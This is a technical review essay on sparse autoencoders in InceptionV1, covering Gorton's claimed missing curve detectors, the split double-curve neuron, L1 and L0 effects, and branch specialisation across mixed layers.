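The example from conv2d1 is conv2d1/f/196, which responds to brightness gradients (gradual changes from light to dark). The neuron that contributes most to it is conv2d1/n/44, which the Circuits researchers could not classify. The SAE splits this neuron into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. The neuron probably had no place in the catalogue because it contributes to several kinds of feature, most of which appear elsewhere in the catalogue.

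It is less certain that brightness gradients were invisible in conv2d1 before. The catalogue lists a family of low-frequency neurons in that layer, and a gradual change in brightness is a low-frequency pattern. The neuron with the largest weight in a feature may not be the one whose responses match it best. Correlating the activations of conv2d1/f/196 with those of all 64 neurons over many photographs would test this. If one of the low-frequency neurons correlated strongly with the feature, the feature would be a cleaner version of a neuron already in the catalogue.

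Gorton's example from mixed3b is mixed3b/n/376, a neuron that was already fairly easy to interpret. Boundary detectors in this layer combine several signs that one object ends and another begins, such as a change in colour or texture. This neuron responds to boundaries but prefers those with fur on one side. The SAE splits it into a general boundary feature, mixed3b/f/95, and a fur-specific boundary feature, both in the same orientation. If the split is right, it would help researchers interpret circuits. A weight from an earlier texture detector to mixed3b/n/376 might help detect boundaries or fur, and the two features would let researchers separate these roles.

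However, an SAE's training objective can favor such a split even if the network's does not. Every furry boundary is also a boundary, so the general feature should fire for it too. Two active features incur a larger sparsity penalty than one, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out for features that stand in this relation. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe a common result that they call feature absorption. A feature for American cities may fail to fire for New York and Detroit because each has its own feature. The specific feature's direction then includes the general one's, and the general feature has arbitrary exceptions.

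If this happened in mixed3b, then mixed3b/f/95, the feature that Gorton calls a generic boundary detector, would detect only boundaries without fur. Her photographs could not reveal this, because she chose them by how strongly they activate the feature, which leaves out cases where it should have fired but didn't. Testing for it would require collecting photographs of furry boundaries without regard to the feature's activation, then checking whether it responds to them.

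The examples also don't show how many of the 2,944 dictionary entries are as clear. Even if only one in twenty were, the smallest dictionary, with 128 entries, would have about six clear enough to use in the figure. A count would require a random sample of features and neurons, mixed together so that the person judging them doesn't know which are which. It would also have to include the dead features, which have no photographs to judge.

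### The double-curve neuron

Gorton's most detailed example of a split is mixed3b/n/359, one of the double curve detectors that help fill the gaps between the ten clean ones. It responds to curves in two very different orientations, so Gorton suspected superposition, with two curve features sharing one neuron.

The SAE partly confirmed this. Three features place the most weight on mixed3b/n/359. One responds to left curves, one to right curves, and the third to both, much as the neuron does. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the SAE. She trained two more SAEs with higher L1 coefficients, found the features in each that corresponded to the original three, and compared their maximum activations. As the coefficient increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the left and right features rose.

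The SAEs must have moved some of the activation from the double-curve feature to the two single-curve features, because the double-curve feature's maximum fell while the other two grew. A stronger L1 penalty can't explain this just by lowering activations in general, since that would have reduced all three.

It is harder to tell whether this movement corrects an error. In a simplified layer of three neurons, neuron 359 fires for both left and right curves, the second neuron fires only for left curves and the third fires only for right curves. A left curve produces the vector (5, 12, 0) and a right curve produces (5, 0, 12). A dictionary can account for these vectors with only a left feature and a right feature. It can also include a double-curve feature that points along neuron 359 and takes over some or all of that neuron's activation. The table shows three ways to reconstruct the left-curve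 vector exactly.

| Activation of double-curve feature | Activation of left feature | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 17λ |
| 2 | 12.4 | 14.4λ |
| 0 | 13 | 13λ |

The penalty is lowest without the double-curve feature. In this idealised case any positive coefficient favours that solution, but in practice a very weak penalty may not be enough for the SAE to reach it. As the SAE gets closer, the double-curve feature shrinks and the left and right features grow on their respective curves, which is the pattern Gorton found.

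The calculation does not depend on how the network uses neuron 359. Even if the next layer used that neuron as a signal that a curve of either kind is present, the activation vectors would still be (5, 12, 0) and (5, 0, 12), and a stronger penalty would still remove the double-curve feature. The experiment would therefore have had the same result whether the feature was an error or a signal that the network uses.

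InceptionV1's complex Gabor neurons combine detectors for opposite cases, and a neuron that responds to either of two curves could be another such combination. But the two curves have very different orientations, and a signal that cannot distinguish them has no obvious use. Gorton's suspicion is therefore more plausible, though the support for it comes from general expectations about curves rather than from the retraining.

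The retraining does provide evidence against another possibility, that the double-curve feature detects both curves together, as in a narrow shape with a curved edge on each side. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* argues that the L1 penalty can make SAEs learn common combinations of features in place of the individual ones, because one feature for the combination incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* examines the same effect in a very small artificial network. If the double-curve feature detected such a combination, a stronger penalty should have favored it, but the feature became weaker.

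### Evidence on weak and strong penalties

Experiments with artificial data, where researchers know the true features because they created them, offer some support for Gorton's view that too weak a penalty can produce mixed features. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single entry on data with two features that tended to occur together. The entry mixed the two features with an L1 coefficient of 0.001, but recovered one of them correctly with a coefficient of 0.1.

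This is the effect Gorton hoped for, but the conditions differ from hers. The SAE in the experiment had too few entries for the features, and an SAE with enough entries learned both correctly despite the correlation. Gorton's dictionary for mixed3b has eight times as many entries as the layer has neurons. Left and right curves also probably coincide at one position less often than chance, because a curve that bends one way leaves little room for another. When Chanin and colleagues made their two features co-occur less often than chance, the entry learned one feature minus the other, and a higher L1 coefficient did not help. A feature that responds positively to both curves does not fit that result.

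*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) provides a closer comparison. The researchers trained SAEs with different values of L0 on synthetic data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some of them but still learned many correctly. Gradually reducing L0 from 20 to 11 during training also recovered the correct features. If Gorton's first SAE had too many active features, a stronger penalty could have corrected the double-curve feature similarly.

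But the same experiment shows that an SAE can also be too sparse. With an L0 of 5, every entry in the SAE mixed several features. Training favored this mixed dictionary because its reconstruction error at that sparsity was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that, in their setting, this happens whenever L0 is below the true value. The L0 of Gorton's three SAEs might be too high or too low, and the maximum activations of three features are not enough to tell which.

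The researchers propose a way to look for the right L0 when the true features are unknown. Dictionary entries that mix features tend to resemble one another because they contain pieces of the same features, so the proposed measure is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of directions in the dictionary. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. Gorton's three SAEs would be easy to compare on this measure, but three points could at most show a trend. The measure also suits features that are perpendicular to one another, as they were in the main experiments. Curve features at neighbouring orientations may not be perpendicular because the curves themselves are similar, so the lowest average would not necessarily mark the best description of mixed3b.

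Replacing the L1 penalty with TopK would not remove the double-curve feature's disadvantage, because a left curve would still need two active entries with the feature and only one without it.

### Tests for the double-curve feature

One useful test that needs only the SAEs Gorton already trained is to search for photographs in which the double-curve feature fires while the left and right features are inactive. In the simplified layer, these would produce a vector such as (5, 0, 0). No combination of the left and right features can produce that vector, since activations cannot be negative and either feature would also raise a second neuron. If such photographs were common, the SAE would need the double-curve feature to reconstruct their activations, and a stronger penalty should not remove it completely. If the feature fired only alongside one of the other two, the SAE could reconstruct the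 activations without it. Maximum activations can't distinguish these cases, because each comes from a single extreme example.

Measuring the reconstruction error on images of curves would also help. If the error stayed nearly constant as the double-curve feature shrank, the single-curve features would now be encoding what that feature had encoded. If it rose more than the error on other images, the stronger penalty would have removed information about curves. Training several SAEs at each coefficient would show whether these changes are larger than the ordinary variation between runs, which can be considerable.

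One could also repeat the retraining on artificial data with known features. One dataset would contain only left and right curve features that share a neuron, and another would add a double-curve feature that sometimes occurs alone. If the double-curve feature learned by the SAEs shrank equally on both datasets as the coefficient rose, Gorton's result would not help show which dataset mixed3b resembles. If it vanished on the first and levelled off on the second, the size of what remained in her strongest SAE would help show this.

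None of these tests shows how the rest of the network uses the feature. Finding out requires changing the activations that the next layer, mixed4a, receives and looking at how it responds. Anthropic's notes describe a suitable method, which the researchers tried on a small language model. They set a feature's activation to zero or doubled it, then compared the effect on the model's output with the effect of other changes of the same size. The features had more influence than chance would predict, though the results were preliminary.

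For mixed3b/n/359, the comparison would have to separate the shared signal from the signals for the individual curves. A researcher could take photographs of left curves and replace the shared part of the activation with an equally strong signal from the neurons that respond only to left curves. If the double-curve feature is an error of the SAE, the mixed4a neurons that use left curves should respond much as before. If some of them depend on the shared part, and respond equally when a right curve supplies it, the network uses a double-curve signal, even though an SAE can describe the activations more sparsely without one.

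## The missing curve orientations

Gorton's paper takes its title from curve features that her SAE found in mixed3b. These features respond most strongly to curves at orientations where none of the ten curve neurons has its peak. She concluded that the curve family, the best-studied in InceptionV1, had been missing members.

### What counts as a gap

A gap is a range of orientations in which no curve neuron has its peak, although neighbours with broad tuning still respond there.

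In practice, researchers use "gap" to mean an interval between neighboring peaks clearly wider than the 36 degrees ten evenly spaced neurons would leave. If it meant any orientation at which no neuron peaks, almost every orientation would be in a gap, because ten neurons have only ten peaks. Neither the 2020 article nor Gorton sets a minimum width, so readers have to judge the gaps by eye from the radial plots.

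The intervals between neighbouring peaks add up to 360 degrees, so a wide gap in one place means crowding in another. If the two large gaps at the top of the 2020 plot were each 70 degrees wide, for example, the other eight intervals would average 27.5 degrees. InceptionV1's architecture does not force its detectors to be evenly spaced. Olah and colleagues did impose even spacing on a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1, by requiring half of its neurons to come in 16 copies rotated in steps of 22.5 degrees. That network classified images very badly, but it learned curve detectors like those of mixed3b.

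### The comparison on synthetic curves

Gorton compared how the SAE features and the neurons respond to synthetic curves, which she drew as in the 2020 study. Some features closely match known curve neurons. Others peak at orientations between those where the neurons peak, and according to Gorton they fill several of the gaps.

The matches are a useful check on the SAE, because its training used no information from the catalogue. If the SAE had scrambled the layer's representation of curves, it would probably not have recovered the familiar detectors. However, Gorton gives no correlation between each feature and its neuron, so readers can judge how closely they match only from the plots.

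The plots give responses in standard deviations, as in 2020. This makes the heights of the lobes hard to compare, because a neuron or feature that rarely fires has a small standard deviation. For example, if a neuron fires at 11 per cent of positions and a feature at 1 per cent, and the nonzero activations of both follow an exponential distribution, then a response ten times the average nonzero activation is about 22 standard deviations above the mean for the neuron and about 71 for the feature. The scale doesn't change the orientation at which a response peaks, so the gap-filling result stands, but a taller lobe would not show that a feature detects curves better than a neuron does.

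Gorton plots only a subset of the new detectors and does not give their total number. She also doesn't name the neurons that carry them, although she does so for her brightness-gradient feature in conv2d1. She reports no experiment that removes the new features and measures the effect on later layers or on classification. Her evidence for the new detectors comes from drawn curves, whereas the Circuits researchers had also examined labelled photographs, attribution and incoming weights for the ten neurons.

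Even a complete count of the missing curve detectors might mean little. In a note that Anthropic published in July 2024, Olah considered features that vary continuously. Each value of such a feature has its own direction in activation space, and no direction is privileged, so there are infinitely many potential features. If InceptionV1 represents curve orientation this way, the number of curve features in an SAE depends on its dictionary size and training settings, so the network alone doesn't determine how many curve detectors were missing.

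### Coverage by response and coverage by peaks

Gorton describes the gaps as places where no neuron responds to curves of a given orientation. The 2020 experiment with rotated photographs doesn't support that wording, because at every orientation at least one of the ten neurons fired.

The two results are compatible because they concern the weak and strong versions of the family claim. At least one of the ten neurons fires for a curve at any orientation, but there are some orientations at which none of them peaks. Gorton's features supply some of these missing peaks.

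An orientation without a peak can still be encoded precisely. Take an invented pair of neurons that peak at 0 and 60 degrees. Each has Gaussian tuning with a width (standard deviation) of 30 degrees, so it responds to a curve at orientation θ with

exp(−(θ − p)² / 1800)

where p is the neuron's preferred orientation. A curve at 20 degrees produces responses of 0.80 and 0.41. If a is the response of the neuron at 0 degrees and b that of the neuron at 60 degrees, then

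θ = 30 − 15 ln(a/b)

which gives 20 degrees for this curve. Doubling the strength of the curve doubles both responses and leaves the ratio unchanged. Two neurons are therefore enough to identify every orientation between their peaks. Biological vision makes use of the same principle. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, cites visual hyperacuity, in which the graded activity of many detectors gives a finer reading than their spacing would suggest.

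The ratio is less reliable when two curves appear at the same position. If their effects add, curves at 0 and 60 degrees together produce equal responses in the two neurons, just as a single, stronger curve at 30 degrees does. A separate signal for 30 degrees would resolve the ambiguity, so the network could benefit from having one. The main question about Gorton's new features is whether they show that it does.

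### Storage across polysemantic neurons

If superposition explains the new features, InceptionV1 does have separate signals for the missing orientations, but it spreads them over neurons that also respond to other things.

The double curve detectors are obvious candidates because the Circuits researchers had already credited them with helping to fill the gaps. If the invented pair is joined by a third neuron that responds with strength 1 to curves at both 30 and 180 degrees, a curve at 30 degrees produces the vector (0.61, 0.61, 1), and a curve at 180 degrees produces approximately (0, 0, 1). The third neuron alone can't distinguish the two curves, but the vectors differ clearly. An SAE could therefore learn a feature for 30 degrees that puts its largest weight on the double-curve neuron.

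Gorton's experiment with mixed3b/n/359 makes this plausible, because the SAE split that neuron into a left-curve feature and a right-curve feature. She doesn't specify whether either is among the features that fill the gaps. Plotting their radial tuning curves beside those of the ten neurons would show whether either peaks in a gap. If one did, mixed3b/n/359 would be a neuron outside the ten that carries at least one missing orientation.

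### Interpolation between curve neurons

The SAE itself could also produce the new features, because a feature can peak between two neurons even if nothing in the layer responds specifically to the orientation in between. For example, suppose an SAE feature adds the two responses from the invented pair, applies a bias of −1.2 and passes the result through a ReLU.

| Curve orientation | Neuron at 0° | Neuron at 60° | Sum | Feature after bias and ReLU |
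|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000 | 0.135 | 1.135 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.946 | 0.249 | 1.195 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.801 | 0.411 | 1.212 | 0.012 |
| 30° | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.213 | 0.013 |
| 60° | 0.135 | 1.000 | 1.135 | 0 |

The feature is inactive at both neurons' peaks and active only from about 12 to 48 degrees. The example contains only two neurons with overlapping tuning and no detector for curves at 30 degrees, but the feature would look like a clean one on a radial plot scaled to its own standard deviation.

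The L1 penalty can encourage an SAE to learn this kind of feature. If the SAE reconstructs the responses to a curve at 30 degrees with one dictionary entry per neuron, the penalty is 0.607λ + 0.607λ, or about 1.21λ. A single entry that points equally along both neurons reconstructs the same responses with a penalty of 0.86λ. As with the double-curve feature, the result doesn't depend on whether any later layer uses the signal.

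Experiments on artificial data confirm that the training objective can produce extra features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The data contained no separate features, yet larger SAEs divided the circle into narrower arcs, each with its own dictionary entry. The loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of entries. Gorton's SAE for mixed3b used the same kind of activation function and penalty, so it might have divided the range of curve orientations in the same way.

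When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the circle, and extra entries soon brought no further improvement. Michaud and colleagues considered this perhaps their most important observation, because real features may vary in strength too. Curves in photographs do vary in strength, as some are faint or incomplete.

In the case of the invented feature, if the curve is 2 per cent weaker, the sum at 30 degrees falls to 1.19 and the feature stops firing. If the curve is 6 per cent stronger, the sum at each neuron's peak rises above 1.2, so the feature also fires for the curves it is supposed to exclude. A fixed bias can therefore isolate the middle of the gap only when all curves have almost the same strength.

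An SAE that reads more neurons can avoid this problem. Suppose two more curve neurons have the same tuning but peak at −60 and 120 degrees. The feature gives each of them a weight of −8.4, keeps weights of 1 on the original pair and has no bias. It is still silent at 0 and 60 degrees, and its response at 30 degrees is about 1.03. Because there is no bias, the response scales with the strength of the curve. This doesn't work on a circle in a plane, because a feature without a bias always fires for half the circle. The circle experiment may therefore underestimate how easily an SAE can interpolate in mixed3b, where curves excite many neurons.

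But this solution depends on very broad tuning, because the neuron at −60 degrees must still respond weakly to a curve at 0 degrees to suppress the feature there. The real neuron mixed3b/n/379 appears to stop firing about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. If the other curve neurons are similar, they could provide this suppression only where their peaks are less than about 45 degrees apart.

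The simpler feature with a fixed bias also fails in wide gaps. For Gaussian neurons with a width of 30 degrees, the sum of two neighbours is lower in the middle of the gap than at their peaks once the peaks are more than about 66 degrees apart. No bias can then silence the feature at the peaks while leaving it active in the middle. Interpolation between curve neurons therefore explains features in narrow gaps well, but features in the middle of wide gaps less well, and there the double-curve neurons or other carriers are more likely. The widths of the gaps that Gorton's features fill would be useful evidence, and she could read them from her existing plots.

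### Later evidence for slicing

Other work has found that SAEs split continuous properties across several features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examined how several types of SAE represent years and days of the week. Individual features responded to limited ranges of values, much as sensory neurons do, and only the whole group described the underlying property. A set of curve features that peak at neighbouring orientations fits this pattern.

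*Structuring Sparsity* applies the same idea to InceptionV1. It confirms that SAE features fill most of the gaps between the curve neurons, but attributes the large number of curve features to the SAE rather than the network, because a different method can capture all orientations with one small subspace.

This supports the view that the number of curve features is arbitrary, but it doesn't show which neurons carry the missing orientations. A subspace can include weights on double-curve and other polysemantic neurons as well as on the ten curve neurons. The network could represent orientation continuously and still rely on polysemantic neurons to do so well in the gaps. Even a single feature could reflect both slicing and superposition.

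### Measurements that could separate the explanations

The simplest first check would be to examine the SAE's decoder weights. If a new feature interpolates between the curve neurons on either side of the gap, most of its weight should fall on those two neurons. For a decoder direction of length 1, entries of 0.7 on both neurons account for 98 per cent of the squared length, whereas entries of 0.3 account for only 18 per cent, with the rest on other neurons.

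Both explanations predict some weight on the neighbours, because they respond to curves in the gap, so the weight on other neurons is more informative. A researcher could check whether other neurons contribute, without relying on the SAE, by showing synthetic curves to every neuron in the branch and looking for any that respond more strongly to curves inside the gap than to those on either side. Such a neuron could carry a signal that the neighbours don't provide.

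One could test this more directly by ablation, setting every neuron except the ten curve neurons to zero before passing the activations to the SAE. An interpolating feature should respond to curves in the gap much as before, while a feature that depends on polysemantic neurons should respond less or not at all. The reverse ablation, which removes only the neighbouring curve neurons, is harder to interpret because a feature that combines them with a double-curve neuron might also fall below its threshold.

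Testing whether InceptionV1 uses the signal would again require altering the activations that mixed4a receives. Part of the feature's direction may lie along the neighbouring curve neurons, which later layers use anyway, so it would be better to subtract only the part that lies on other neurons. If mixed4a then responded less to shapes that contain curves in the gap, while its responses to other curves stayed the same, the network would be using a signal outside the ten curve neurons. The same intervention could be used to measure the effect on classification, though a single curve orientation may matter too little to change accuracy visibly.

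Before running this experiment, researchers could check a prediction based on the weights from the curve detectors into mixed4a's circle detectors. A circle detector needs each curve orientation at a particular place around the circle. If polysemantic neurons carry a missing orientation, their weights into the circle detector should tend to be positive where that orientation belongs.

This calculation must again exclude the neighbouring curve neurons. If both have a weight of 2 into the circle detector at that position, and the new feature points equally along them, the feature's combined weight is 0.71 × 2 + 0.71 × 2, or about 2.8. This apparently strong connection only restates the two neurons' weights. Because there is also a max-pooling step between mixed3b and mixed4a, the weights can guide the ablation but can't replace it.

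The network with 16 forced rotations would be a good control because its curve detectors are evenly spaced, without InceptionV1's irregular gaps. If an SAE trained on its activations still produced curve features between the 16 orientations, this would be strong evidence that SAEs add such features even when the family is complete. The result would apply most directly to InceptionV1's narrower gaps, because the forced copies are only 22.5 degrees apart.

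## Convolution branches and the later layers

Gorton's extra curve features all came from the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, which supplies 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. She had good reason to look there, since Voss, Goh and colleagues had found all 30 of the layer's curve-related neurons in that branch (*Branch Specialization*, 2021), including detectors for double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes.

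In an ordinary layer, a curve detector is equally likely to be any neuron, but in a branched layer, neurons of one type often gather in one branch. This clustering is called branch specialisation. The earliest known case is AlexNet, whose builders split its first two layers in half to train it on two graphics cards. Black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one half and low-frequency colour detectors in the other. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, and also in other architectures with a split at the start.

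All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch. If they had been placed at random, the chance of this would be less than one in 10²⁰. In mixed3a, all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. The chance of this under random placement is less than one in 10⁸. These figures rule out random placement, but they don't show what caused the clustering.

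One possible cause of branch specialisation is filter size, since curves may need a large filter. Voss and colleagues raised this objection themselves and answered that mixed3a and mixed3b contain fairly similar features at the same scale, yet the 5×5 branch in mixed3a has no curves and the one in mixed3b has no colour detectors. AlexNet is better evidence against this explanation, because its two halves specialise even though their filters are the same size. Filter size may still affect which branch of InceptionV1 contains the curves.

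They attribute this to a feedback loop during training. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b first compresses its input to 32 channels. If some of these channels happen to carry parts of curves, the 96 neurons that take them as input can easily become curve detectors, and training then pushes the channels to carry more parts of curves. The branch also has a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which use the same parts.

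Branches may also follow a grouping that forms even in layers without branches. Voss and colleagues took the absolute values of the weights between InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers, which have no branches, and looked for the main pattern in how the neurons connect. This pattern separated colour from black and white, as the two halves of AlexNet do. The next pattern appeared to separate neurons by frequency. When they trained a small model with four branches at the start, the branches differed in both frequency and colour.

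All of this evidence comes from counting neurons. Each neuron belongs to exactly one branch, but a feature that combines several neurons can belong to more than one branch.

### Features that span branches

Gorton at first assumed that features would stay within a branch. She reasoned that the network represents a feature most efficiently with the smallest filter that can capture it, so all the neurons for that feature should have the same filter size. The 2021 results already gave some reason to doubt this, since it isn't obvious that telling colour from black and white requires the largest filters in mixed3a.

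In the revised paper, she trained an SAE on all of mixed3b and measured how much of each feature lay in the 5×5 branch. The most specialised feature had about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. Some features had almost none, and many seemed to be spread across branches. The features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch were disproportionately curve detectors. She concluded that cross-branch superposition, in which a feature combines neurons from different branches, was much more significant than she had expected.

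Gorton's measure compares the size of a feature's direction within the branch with its size over the whole layer, leaving out negative weights. She calls this size a norm but doesn't specify which norm, and the choice affects the baseline. For a direction with equal positive weights on all 480 neurons in mixed3b, adding up the weights gives the 5×5 branch 96/480 of the total, or 20 per cent, while using Euclidean length gives √96/√480, or about 45 per cent. The table gives both baselines for mixed3b and several later layers, using the neuron counts from Szegedy and colleagues' published design.

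| Layer | Neurons in 5×5 branch | Neurons in layer | Baseline for summed weights | Baseline for Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 96 | 480 | 20% | 45% |
| mixed4c | 64 | 512 | 12.5% | 35% |
| mixed4d | 64 | 528 | 12% | 35% |
| mixed4e | 128 | 832 | 15% | 39% |
| mixed5b | 128 | 1,024 | 12.5% | 35% |

For mixed3b, a score of 80 per cent is well above both baselines and a score near zero is well below them. Scores in between are ambiguous. A feature that scores 45 per cent could have no preference for the branch or more than twice its even share there, depending on the baseline.

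The norm also determines how much small weights count. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.9 on one curve neuron and 0.005 on each of the 384 neurons outside the branch. The small weights add up to 1.92, so the feature scores 32 per cent by summed weights but 99 per cent by Euclidean length. Some of the apparent spreading across branches could therefore come from many weights too small to matter.

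A feature's score can also be high or low by chance. If a feature had five equal weights on randomly chosen neurons in mixed3b, all five would miss the 5×5 branch about a third of the time, so a near-zero score would be unremarkable. At least four would fall in the branch about 0.7 per cent of the time. Gorton's usual expansion factor of 8 would give a dictionary of 3,840 features, and if all were like this, about 26 would reach 80 per cent by chance. Shuffling the neurons' branch labels and repeating the measurement would show how much concentration to expect by chance from the real weights. But chance would not favour curve detectors, and the SAE was trained without branch labels, so these detectors' prominence supports the 2021 finding.

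Superposition plausibly explains why features spread across branches, but weights on several branches don't establish it. Suppose a neuron in the 5×5 branch detects boundaries and one in the 3×3 branch detects fur. If the two often fire together, the sparsity penalty may lead the SAE to merge them into one feature, even though the network represents boundaries and fur separately. Testing the network on images with boundaries but no fur would help distinguish such a merged feature from a true combined signal, which should keep its proportions across the two branches.

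Gorton maintains that the features from her single-branch SAEs are still valid and that these SAEs only miss other features. This is reasonable as a claim that the features exist, but less so as a claim that each one represents a single thing. For example, a left-curve feature could have the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a right-curve feature the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), with only the first neuron in the 5×5 branch. An SAE that reads the whole layer can separate the curves, but one that reads only this branch receives 0.6 in both cases and cannot tell them apart.

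The double-curve feature associated with mixed3b/n/359 could partly result from this restriction. That is less likely because curve features are concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but if the 80 per cent is a share of summed weight, even the most concentrated feature has about a fifth of its positive weight outside that branch. Gorton does not report looking for a double-curve feature in the whole-layer SAE, which would be a simple check.

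Gorton also applied the measure to two later layers and called the results preliminary. Mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b. In mixed5b, a small fraction of features were very concentrated in the 5×5 branch, while most were more distributed. She suggested that superposition might have hidden branch specialisation from researchers who studied neurons, and left open what the concentrated features detect.

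### Animals and colours in the mixed4 layers

Bozoukov looked for such features in the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. His paper, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, appeared at a 2025 CVPR workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision. He trained his SAEs on whole layers because of Gorton's finding about cross-branch superposition.

Each SAE had 16 times as many features as its layer has neurons, or 8,192 for mixed4b and 13,312 for mixed4e, and kept the 32 highest-scoring features at each position. Bozoukov trained each SAE on about a billion activation vectors, counting repeats, compared with Gorton's 5 billion. He used the ten vectors with the largest norm from each image, while Gorton sampled randomly but favoured vectors with larger norms. These layers have 196 positions per image, so he used about 5 per cent of each image's vectors.

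Bozoukov also tied the encoder to the decoder, so that each feature uses the same direction to read an activation and to reconstruct it. He did this, like choosing TopK, to avoid dead features. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) had proposed TopK SAEs for language models. In a LessWrong discussion of *a list of 45 mech interp project ideas from apollo research*, Leo Gao reported that starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder greatly reduces the number of dead features. Bozoukov appears to have kept the two tied throughout training, which is more restrictive.

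In the earlier example with neurons A and B, the encoder kept the edge feature inactive during hatching by subtracting B from A. A tied encoder with no offsets cannot do this, so hatching of strength 5 gives scores of 3 for edge, 4 for green and 5 for hatching. If k = 2, the SAE keeps green along with hatching and reconstructs (3, 4) as (3, 8). The same kind of error could occur in Bozoukov's SAEs wherever fewer than 32 features are really present. He reports neither the reconstruction error nor the number of dead features.

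He describes the following features in the 5×5 branches:

- In mixed4a, features respond to complex geometric shapes. Voss and colleagues had guessed as much in 2021, without a full classification of the layer.
- In mixed4b, they respond to animals in particular poses and positions, such as animals facing left.
- In mixed4c, some respond to pose or position and others to animals in general.
- In mixed4d and mixed4e, they respond to particular kinds of animal, especially dogs.

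Colour features in mixed4d have much of their weight in the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov's introduction also lists the 1×1 branch of mixed4a among those studied, but in the abstract he claims specialisation in only one 1×1 branch, and his graphs cover only the 1×1 branch of mixed4d.

Examples of animal features in a branch are weak evidence that it specialises in animals. Around 120 of ImageNet's thousand categories are dog breeds, and many more are other animals, so a network trained on it needs many animal features, and any branch of mixed4d might contain dozens. Bozoukov's paper does not examine the 3×3 branches, which are the largest in most of these layers. If animal features were equally common there, the 5×5 branches would not be specialised. One could settle this by labelling a random sample of features without knowing their branch scores, then comparing the scores of animal features with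 those of the rest.

The branch scores Bozoukov does report are hard to interpret because he doesn't specify whether they are shares of summed weight or ratios of Euclidean lengths. He gives about 40 per cent of the total norm for one animal feature in mixed4c, which he regards as specialised in the 5×5 branch. That is more than three times the baseline of 12.5 per cent if it is a share of summed weight, but barely above the baseline of 35 per cent if it is a ratio of lengths. The scores for animal-part features in mixed4d, between 0.4 and 0.6, are ambiguous in the same way. He also doesn't specify whether he left out negative weights, as Gorton did.

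A position feature is more likely to respond to an animal on the left of its input patch than on the left of the whole image, because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere and padding gives only some information about the image's edges. If the response moved with the animal when it was shifted across the image, the feature would be encoding relative position. Features for animals that face left or right do not have this ambiguity.

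Bozoukov also claims that similar features appear in branches with the same filter size from layer to layer. His examples from mixed4b to mixed4e loosely fit this claim, because animals appear in all four 5×5 branches. The pattern does not extend to the earlier layers, where the 5×5 branch has no curves in mixed3a but all of the curve-related neurons in mixed3b. Voss and colleagues used this change to argue that filter size is not the whole explanation. A general rule linking feature type to filter size would weaken their argument.

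### Weights between features

To support his claim about consistency between layers, Bozoukov looked for a circuit made of features. A circuit made of neurons can use the network's weights directly, but a connection between features has to take into account all the neurons that each feature combines. Olah and colleagues had given a formula for this in 2020:

weight between features = n₁ W n₂ᵀ

Here n₁ is the direction of the earlier feature, W is the table of weights between the two layers, and n₂ is the direction of the later feature. The superscript T turns n₂ into a column so that the multiplication works.

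For example, suppose the earlier layer again contains neurons A and B, and the next layer contains neurons C and D. A has a weight of 4 into C and 1 into D. B has a weight of −3 into C and 2 into D. The later feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6) over C and D.

| Earlier feature | Direction over A and B | Effect on C | Effect on D | Weight into later feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edge | (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8 |
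| green | (0, 1) | −3 | 2 | 0.8 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = −1.2 |
| hatching | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 2.2 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32 |

A and B both have large weights into C, but their effects on C cancel for hatching. Someone who studied the neurons separately would have trouble seeing this.

In a convolutional network, this calculation gives a separate weight for each relative position, so a 5×5 filter produces 25 weights between a pair of features and a 3×3 filter produces nine. If the later feature spans several branches, the researcher has to add their contributions. The pooling branch doesn't fit the formula, because the maximum it takes depends on the image.

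The formula also ignores the ReLU after each neuron. With the weights above, a green patch of strength 1 gives −3 at C and 2 at D. The ReLU changes the −3 to zero, so the later feature receives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The calculated weight of −1.2 therefore has the wrong sign unless something else is already exciting C. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe a related difficulty in language models, where an SAE feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The resulting circuits are either too large to handle or fail to separate what happens on one input from what happens in general.

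### The circuit from mixed4b to mixed4d

Running the network with part of its activity removed avoids this problem because the ReLUs operate as usual. Bozoukov describes one such method. He ablates the activation vector most closely related to a feature, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and looks for the feature most similar to that vector by cosine similarity. He offers this as an alternative to the weight formula but doesn't specify which method produced his published circuit.

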